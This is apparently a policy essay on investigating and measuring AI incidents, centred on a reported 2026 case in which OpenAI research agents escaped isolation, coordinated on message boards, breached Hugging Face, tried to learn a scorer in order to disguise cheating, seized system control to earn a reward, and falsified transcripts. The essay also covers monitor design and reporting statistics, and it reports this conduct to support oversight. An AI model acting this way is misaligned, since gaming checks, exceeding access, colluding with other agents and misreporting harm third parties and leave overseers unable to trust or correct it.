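People should verify the key facts, and companies should cross-check them with AI models from outside the family that caused the incident. METR seems to have relied heavily on OpenAI's own models to read transcripts of OpenAI's agents. Cross-checking is sensible, but using another company's model could mean sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on a locked-down computer would avoid that, if the model were good enough.

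The Russian technology site iXBT reports that the agencies want companies to find the root cause as well as fix the vulnerability the agent used. OpenAI's experience in July shows how the two differ. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths its agents had used. On July 8, after evaluations had resumed, agents found a different way to build a message board. They ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access existed. Blocking the paths had not removed the model's tendency to look for others.

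Before restarting agents, a company should:

- rebuild the model, software and tools from copies it has verified
- patch or report any vulnerability the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work
- verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions
- write down the decision and the remaining risk

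The Vanguard USA adds that senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk. Rebuilding matters because agents can leave behind material that can be used to regain access. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model used material left over from the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access.

If the incident happened during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which means the repair should neither reinforce the behavior nor make it harder to detect next time. A developer that only punished suspicious reasoning could make the behavior harder to detect, because the model might keep misbehaving but stop writing about it.

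A successful replay is weak evidence on its own that a monitor works, because the engineers already know what the agent did and can adjust the monitor until it catches exactly that. They should test it on variations its designers haven't seen, and on ordinary runs to count false alarms. If a monitor flags one ordinary run in 200 and the company has a million runs a month, staff will get 5,000 false alarms a month, or about seven an hour.

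### Victims' records

In TechRadar, Mitiga's cofounder objects that the agencies wrote for AI laboratories and neglected the organizations that the laboratories' agents harm. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent at the time. He also objects that the agencies' list of things to monitor leaves out accounts and access tokens, which agents use to act on other people's systems.

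He is right that victims' records deserve more attention. An agent can describe its own actions wrongly, but the system it breaks into normally keeps a separate log. That log may not last long enough, though. He gives three delays from this year, and with the typical 90-day retention period they would have left victims very little time:

| Event | Delay before detection, notice or confirmation | Time left before a 90-day log disappears |
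|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days until detection | 18 days |
| OpenAI's breach in Australia | 84 days until notice | 6 days |
| Google's Gemini breaching three companies | About four months until confirmation | None; the log is gone about a month earlier |

A retention period of at least six months would have covered all three. To limit the loss of privacy, an organization could keep records of each account's actions for the full period and delete message contents sooner.

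The criticism goes a little too far, because the agencies do tell laboratories to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But a laboratory can do this only if it finds out what happened. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says later phases of the work may address the training and evaluation of agentic AI, but those phases could still leave out victims that don't use agents.

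### Incidents that nobody can repeat

NIST IR 8621, the report on the agency's May 2026 workshop, identifies further gaps. For example, investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, ExecutiveGov reports.

The 200 replays in the pharmacy example all began when the agent opened the malicious email. If nobody had preserved that moment, investigators would have had to simulate whole working days. Suppose the agent opened the email with the customer files at hand on one simulated day in 300, and leaked the files in 30% of those cases. Investigators would then see a leak about once in 1,000 days, and would have a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000 simulated days. A failed attempt to reproduce an incident is therefore poor evidence that it didn't happen. Saving the agent's state shortly before the failure makes the test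 far more efficient.

Ordinary security monitoring may also miss hidden instructions or a change in a model's behavior, because it covers networks, devices and accounts. Participants wanted records of the agent's reasoning as well. According to MeriTalk, they recognized that preserving prompts and outputs for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them. The report doesn't resolve this conflict.

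Containment is also harder, because isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to many connected services. The report therefore stresses keeping detailed records of which models and agents are in use. OpenAI had this kind of problem in July. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint.

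### What the Hugging Face investigations found

OpenAI and METR, which worked with Redwood Research, both studied the July intrusion. OpenAI could search millions of recorded runs, including runs from training. METR's team had a much smaller sample, nearly all from one week. The team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check the report's claims.

Both investigations point to tasks that the agents couldn't complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those 22% of the tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI knew that the test's creators thought a fraction of the tasks might be impossible, though some of the unsolved ones may only be very hard.

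OpenAI also found causes in training. In one exercise, it told an agent to make a social media post show a particular time, but the agent's interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself control of the underlying system, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI's review found that probing of this kind became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but the number of serious ones rose sharply. A regulator that received only the total count would have missed this increase, so summaries of near misses need to include severity.

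OpenAI and METR explain the agents' attack on Hugging Face differently. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make cheating look legitimate. The explanation matters for the fix, because hiding the answers would help against theft but do little about agents trying to deceive a scorer. METR's explanation is probably better supported for the attack itself, because its team focused on the week of the attack and had a copy of the message board. OpenAI's evidence is stronger on training, which METR didn't study.

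METR found that the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, to help their "peers" and the shared project. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. At least one refused, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Safety researchers could learn a lot by comparing that agent's run with the others.

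METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings can both be true if OpenAI keeps a separate log that agents can't change. But investigators need to know which copy they have, and ideally they should be able to compare the two.

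### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI reports that it has tightened the isolation of high-risk agents and expanded automatic monitoring of their reasoning during training and evaluation. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also setting thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training.

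OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but nobody outside the company seems to have tested it. Staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than an earlier warning.

METR's investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that fuller inquiries ask whether investigators can trace misbehavior to particular training runs, whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned repairs address the causes. OpenAI has partly answered the first question about its own model, but outsiders still can't check the answer.

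### GovAI's case for independent investigation

GovAI argues in its September brief that voluntary investigations of this kind produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It wants governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. EU rules don't currently require an outside investigation.

A reasonable objection is that investigations would take too much staff time. Four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 unauthorized actions by agents between July and October, according to Mitiga's cofounder. If each needed a team of three for a month, the investigations would occupy about 22 people full time over those four months. Few people have the necessary skills, and some of them work for the companies under investigation. A high threshold for opening an investigation would keep the number manageable.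 Investigators could also work in stages. METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

Companies could object that outsiders would see trade secrets and security weaknesses. That concern justifies secure rooms and limited redactions, but not letting the company choose the questions. The LessWrong reader called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US accident investigator, by law if necessary. METR considers its engagement an excellent precedent. Both positions are reasonable, because METR learned far more than outsiders normally do, but the next company could offer less and nobody could require more.

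The NTSB's way of working with manufacturers could also ease the shortage of experts. Manufacturers' engineers help establish the facts, but only NTSB staff do the analysis. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member federal board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks.

GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace agents to whoever runs them. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't at first identify the model behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. A confidential lookup service, where victims could ask which developer uses a particular server or address, might have helped Hugging Face trace the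 events to OpenAI sooner. Identity tags on agents would be less dependable, since an escaped agent can act through other people's accounts, as OpenAI's agents did.

Two other recommendations are easier to put into practice. Governments would specify which data developers must preserve, and would check that developers carry out their repair plans. Such checks matter because parts of OpenAI's August plan described work still in progress. A regulator could ask for evidence of each repair, including a demonstration of the new controls, after three months and again after a year.

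### Turning a finding into a test

To turn an incident into a reusable test, engineers first reduce it to the conditions that seem to have caused it. They recreate those conditions in a safe environment and confirm that the original model still misbehaves there. Then they fix the system and run the test again. Other developers can use the test without the original logs, which avoids many of the privacy and secrecy problems of sharing logs. Some versions of the test should stay private, because a developer that trains on the published version may improve its score without fixing the wider problem.

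OpenAI did part of this after the July intrusion by creating an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In early experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is encouraging for customers but less reassuring about research, since the intrusion happened in an environment without those protections.

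The average rate can also understate the danger. Suppose 10% of agents misbehave without the protections and 0.1% with them. In a group of 20,000 protected agents, about 20 would still misbehave. METR traces the main message board to a single agent, and other agents then joined the board, so a few misbehaving agents may be enough to draw in others. A good test should therefore run some agents together and measure whether misbehavior spreads.

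There are other documented cases of an incident leading to a test or safeguard:

- OpenAI reported the vulnerabilities its agents had used to JFrog, the maker of the affected software, and helped it check the patches. Other companies that use the software can benefit, even if they have no AI agents.
- After withdrawing its excessively flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process. It later published results from such a test for GPT-5.

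Nobody seems to keep a public count of such cases, and developers may make many repairs without announcing them, so it's hard to tell whether the cases are rare or just poorly documented. Incident databases could help by adding a field that links each incident to any test or safeguard that followed, including the reusable tests that SAFE plans to share.

### Revising safety cases and rules

A finding can also undermine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to make such a case about national security before they deploy a frontier system. Any event that weakened one of the case's claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency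 could investigate and then require all relevant developers to strengthen their security.

This approach can catch a warning before anyone is hurt. If a safety case for internal testing had claimed that isolated agents couldn't reach the internet, what OpenAI's staff observed in late May would have disproved it. But the trigger depends on how precise the claim is. A developer that promised "appropriate isolation" could argue that almost nothing had weakened its case, so regulators would need to insist on claims that a specific observation could disprove.

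Incidents can also change laws, though more slowly. Lawmakers who consider amending California's SB 53 after the Hugging Face intrusion will need to separate lessons about one company's setup from lessons that apply to the whole industry. Test results from several developers would help them do that.

### What regulators should ask next

Information should also flow back to regulators. Once researchers know which conditions make a failure more likely, regulators can ask other developers about those conditions. The July findings suggest these tests and questions:

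| Finding | Possible test or monitoring rule | Question for other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved tasks dominated the message board | Give agents impossible tasks and count how often they break rules instead of stopping | Do your evaluations include tasks that no model has solved? |
| Isolated agents exchanged messages | Raise an alert when they leave messages on a shared service | Which services can all your isolated agents write to? |
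| Training rewarded agents for going out of bounds | Check a sample of rewarded runs for broken rules | What share of rewarded runs do you check, and what do you find? |
| Agents falsified parts of transcripts | Compare transcripts with a log stored elsewhere | Can an agent alter the records you would give investigators? |
| Product safeguards greatly reduced misbehavior | Run the same test with and without them | Which safeguards were on during the tests you cite? |

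The standard incident form needs to stay short, so regulators shouldn't add all these questions to it. They could send the questions once to every large developer and add a permanent field only if the answers proved useful. For example, if most developers found that their isolated agents had write access to a shared service, regulators could add a question about shared services for developers to answer after every escape. If only OpenAI had the problem, warning the other developers would be enough.

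Developers would also need to know why a regulator was asking. An engineer who is asked about shared services without an explanation may answer from the design documents, which probably show that the agents are isolated. If the regulator explains that agents elsewhere used such a service to exchange messages, the engineer is more likely to check the logs.

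## Measuring whether the reporting system works

If a regulator receives 100 reports of AI incidents one year and 200 the next, AI systems may have become more dangerous. But more people may have used them, companies may have noticed more of their failures, or journalists may have taken more interest. A new reporting system that works well will also raise the count for a while, because people will report incidents they used to keep to themselves.

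A simple formula shows what lies behind the count:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Regulators usually know only the number of reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how press attention can generate more press attention. AIID published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". Coverage like this could add incidents to AIID even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

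### The denominator problem

To calculate a rate of harm, a regulator has to divide the number of harms by the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the lack of this denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

A fall in reports per use shows that incidents have become rarer only if people still report the same share of them. If reports double from 100 to 200 from one year to the next while uses rise from 1 million to 4 million, the rate halves from 100 reports per million uses to 50. But if people reported half of all incidents in the first year and a quarter in the second, incidents rose from 200 to 800, and the real rate stayed at 200 per million uses.

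Regulators can calculate crash rates for driverless cars because companies must report crashes and there are records of the miles driven. But these rates leave out other problems, such as a car blocking an ambulance without touching it. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). A new California law expands what companies must report, mostly from July 2028.

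Hiring software is much harder to measure. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. Employers don't have to disclose when AI helps screen candidates, and vendors don't report their volume. The hypothetical hiring tool that wrongly ranked 340 applicants might have ranked a total of 1,000 people or a million. Regulators could start by requiring vendors to report how many applicants their tools rank, which vendors probably already know.

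In healthcare there are several possible denominators, and the choice changes the result. Suppose the hospital triage tool harms 12 patients in a year:

| Denominator | Number in the year | Harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every score the tool produces | 600,000 | 2 |
| Every decision in which a nurse responds to a score | 120,000 | 10 |
| Every patient the tool ranks | 60,000 | 20 |

A vendor would probably prefer to advertise the figure of 2. Santoro points out that many hospital record systems don't show which decisions AI informed, though better logging could fix that. He also wants rates broken down by race, sex and insurance status. If half the patients were women and 10 of the 12 harms happened to them, the rate would be about 33 per 100,000 for women and 7 for men, but the overall rate of 20 wouldn't show that difference. Even a precise rate can't establish that the tool caused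 the harm, because that would require comparing these patients with patients treated without it.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

If two databases overlap, we can roughly estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. Suppose one database holds 200 incidents and another holds 150, with 60 in common, so together they contain 290 different incidents. The second database has 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it collects incidents independently of the first, it should also have about 30% of all incidents. The total would then be about 500 (150 ÷ 0.3), with about 210 incidents in neither database.

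AIID and the OECD's monitor both rely on the press, so they will probably both record an incident that makes headlines and both miss one that no journalist hears about. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate too low. In the example, 500 would be closer to the number of incidents that the press covered. If journalists covered only one incident in four, the real total would be 2,000.

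Other problems push the estimate up. Databases that cover different languages or countries will share fewer incidents than independent ones would. Editors may also miss that an entry in each database describes the same event. If they overlooked 10 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise to 600. A source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as regulators' confidential files or complaints to employers, would make the method more useful.

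Investigators with legal powers can measure the gap more directly. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told the attorney general's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of the incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

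### Press records compared with mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues used self-driving cars to test how much a database built from press reports can reveal. They borrowed their approach from public health, where agencies must act on late and incomplete case counts. They sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases rather than estimating an exact risk. The phases are no recorded incidents, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, two "endemic" phases in which incidents persist with or without effective controls, and rare occurrence again because the controls work. A regulator might only monitor a rare type of incident but order audits for one that is expanding.

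The researchers' statistical method tries to correct for reporting delays, growth in use and media attention. They analysed AIID's 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. For the period from 2019 onward, they could compare AIID's record with the collision reports that companies testing driverless cars must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days.

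The monthly counts from AIID and the DMV record barely matched. Their correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for press delays raised it only to 0.20. When the researchers sorted each month into a phase, the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. AIID's data also did not show three of the five turning points in the DMV record, including one in April 2020, when the pandemic probably disrupted testing.

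The study may exaggerate the mismatch. AIID's series seems to include Teslas under human supervision and some incidents outside California, which the DMV reports wouldn't cover. The paper also counts 85 months of overlap, although the dates it gives span only 74. But the two series agree so weakly that the paper's main conclusion, that press counts shouldn't be used as a substitute for mandatory reports, is probably right.

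Abraham and colleagues also found that AIID incidents per mile fell between December 2020 and November 2024, while the raw count stayed flat. The fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274). If there were no real trend, chance would produce an apparent trend at least this strong about 27% of the time, so the fall is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

Deepfake use has no direct measure comparable to miles driven. As a rough substitute, the researchers counted the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, giving older stars less weight. After adjusting for stars and Google searches, they found that deepfake incidents rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed at the higher level for 43 months. Stars are a poor measure of use, though, since many people make deepfakes with commercial apps and never visit GitHub.

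The choice of phase also took judgement. Deepfakes counted as "endemic and mitigated" under the full six-phase rules, but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. They want panels of experts to make such decisions, with the statistics as one input. That is sensible, but they don't seem to have convened a panel, and instead demonstrated the approach by reasoning through the car incidents themselves. A fairer test would use experts who hadn't seen the DMV results.

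### What automatic monitors miss

Developers' own records are incomplete too, because they contain only what a person or program noticed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues took from this study, but only 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also raised more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%.

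One reason is that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. A monitor that counts failed requests doesn't detect a wrong answer that arrives on time, so users often had to report these errors.

Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, about 85% were slow services or failed deployments rather than harms to people, and 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters. All the data comes from one company, which withheld the absolute numbers. The 38.3% also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, so the monitors probably caught less than the remaining 61.7% of everything that went wrong.

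The Microsoft data also lacks a denominator. Incidents rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which the researchers attribute to the models' popularity. That is plausible, but they give no usage figures, so readers can't check whether the rate of incidents per use also rose.

### Official counts so far

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published the number of AI incident reports it has received. Cal OES's reporting page showed no count in August 2026, and its first annual totals aren't due until 2027.

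The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of hacking incidents before the public knew. On September 7, a Commission spokesperson confirmed another incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when it had arrived, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether that report was on time.

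That report followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board between May and July. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, so a published total that counted this as one report would give little idea of its scale. Gaps in the law could also affect the totals. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A count could then be low simply because the law did not require some incidents to be reported.

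### Measures an overseer could check

A legislature or independent auditor could judge the system by how quickly reports arrive and what happens to them, but companies and regulators would have reasons to make both look better than they are.

| Measure | How someone could game it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to detection | Stop searching old logs, or date the event from when staff noticed it | Take the start date from the logs |
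| Time from detection to notice | Delay calling an alert an incident | Start from the first alert that proved correct |
| Share of reports with usable evidence | Attach thousands of irrelevant pages | Have an investigator try to reconstruct a sample of incidents |
| Share investigated | Count a phone call as an investigation, or reject reports before counting | Set a minimum standard and publish the number of rejections |
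| Share of fixes verified | Promise only easy fixes | Have an outsider choose and repeat the tests |
| Repeat incidents | Describe each repeat as a new kind of failure | Have someone outside the company match them |

An overseer should measure the delay before a company detects an incident separately from the delay afterward. With the false tip to the Philadelphia police, nearly all the delay came before Anthropic noticed. Average delays can also make a company look worse for searching more thoroughly. If a company detects nine incidents after two days each, then searches its old logs and finds one that is 200 days old, its average rises from 2 days to about 22. The median stays at 2, so an overseer should publish the median together with the number of very late discoveries.

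Recording the time from detection to containment would also help. California alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape on September 20 within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Measuring only the time to detection would make this look like a success.

The evidence in reports needs its own measure because a report can satisfy the law and still be of little use. According to the statute text on Counsel Stack, California's reporting mechanism must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could supply all four without naming the model's version or saying whether it had kept the logs.

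The share of incidents investigated depends partly on staffing. The National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 3* reports that a California bureau that conducts criminal investigations in workplace safety says it can investigate only some of the 2,300 to 2,800 cases within its remit each year. A low share isn't necessarily bad if the bureau picks the most serious cases. It would be more worrying if nobody had looked at the rest, as happened with much of the warning data before the 2025 collision near Washington. An overseer could therefore publish both the share of incidents that someone assessed and the share that were fully investigated.

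The number of repeat incidents comes closest to measuring whether anyone learned from the reports. But it can rise because detection has improved, or fall because companies have stopped reporting, so it needs a denominator as well.

An overseer could avoid some of these problems by planting test cases. Suppose it secretly adds 50 harmless rule violations to a developer's agent runs, and the monitors catch 40. Because the overseer knows how many violations it planted, it can calculate a detection rate of 80%. With a sample this small, the true rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. The test would fail if staff could recognize the planted cases, and it covers only the kinds of failure the overseer has thought of.

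### What reporting costs

People have argued about the burden of AI incident reporting more than they have measured it. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider mandatory reporting could burden authorities as well as companies, but give no figures. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that SB 53 would make developers spend "significant time and resources" on hypothetical risks, but the statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) includes no estimate.

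Workplace safety spending gives a rough idea of what investigators cost. California's latest budget adds about $2.3 million and 14 positions to the bureau with the case backlog, or roughly $164,000 per position. If an AI investigator cost the same and completed eight cases a year, each case would cost about $20,000, and 100 cases about $2 million. Eight cases a year is a guess, and AI investigators would probably be paid more.

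The length of the form matters to companies. If a developer has 1,000 near misses a month, reporting them would take about 250 full-time staff at 40 hours per report, but only two at 15 minutes per report. Regulators could ask companies to record the hours they spend on each report during a trial period. Companies that oppose the rules would have a reason to exaggerate their hours, so regulators should watch a few of them fill in the form.
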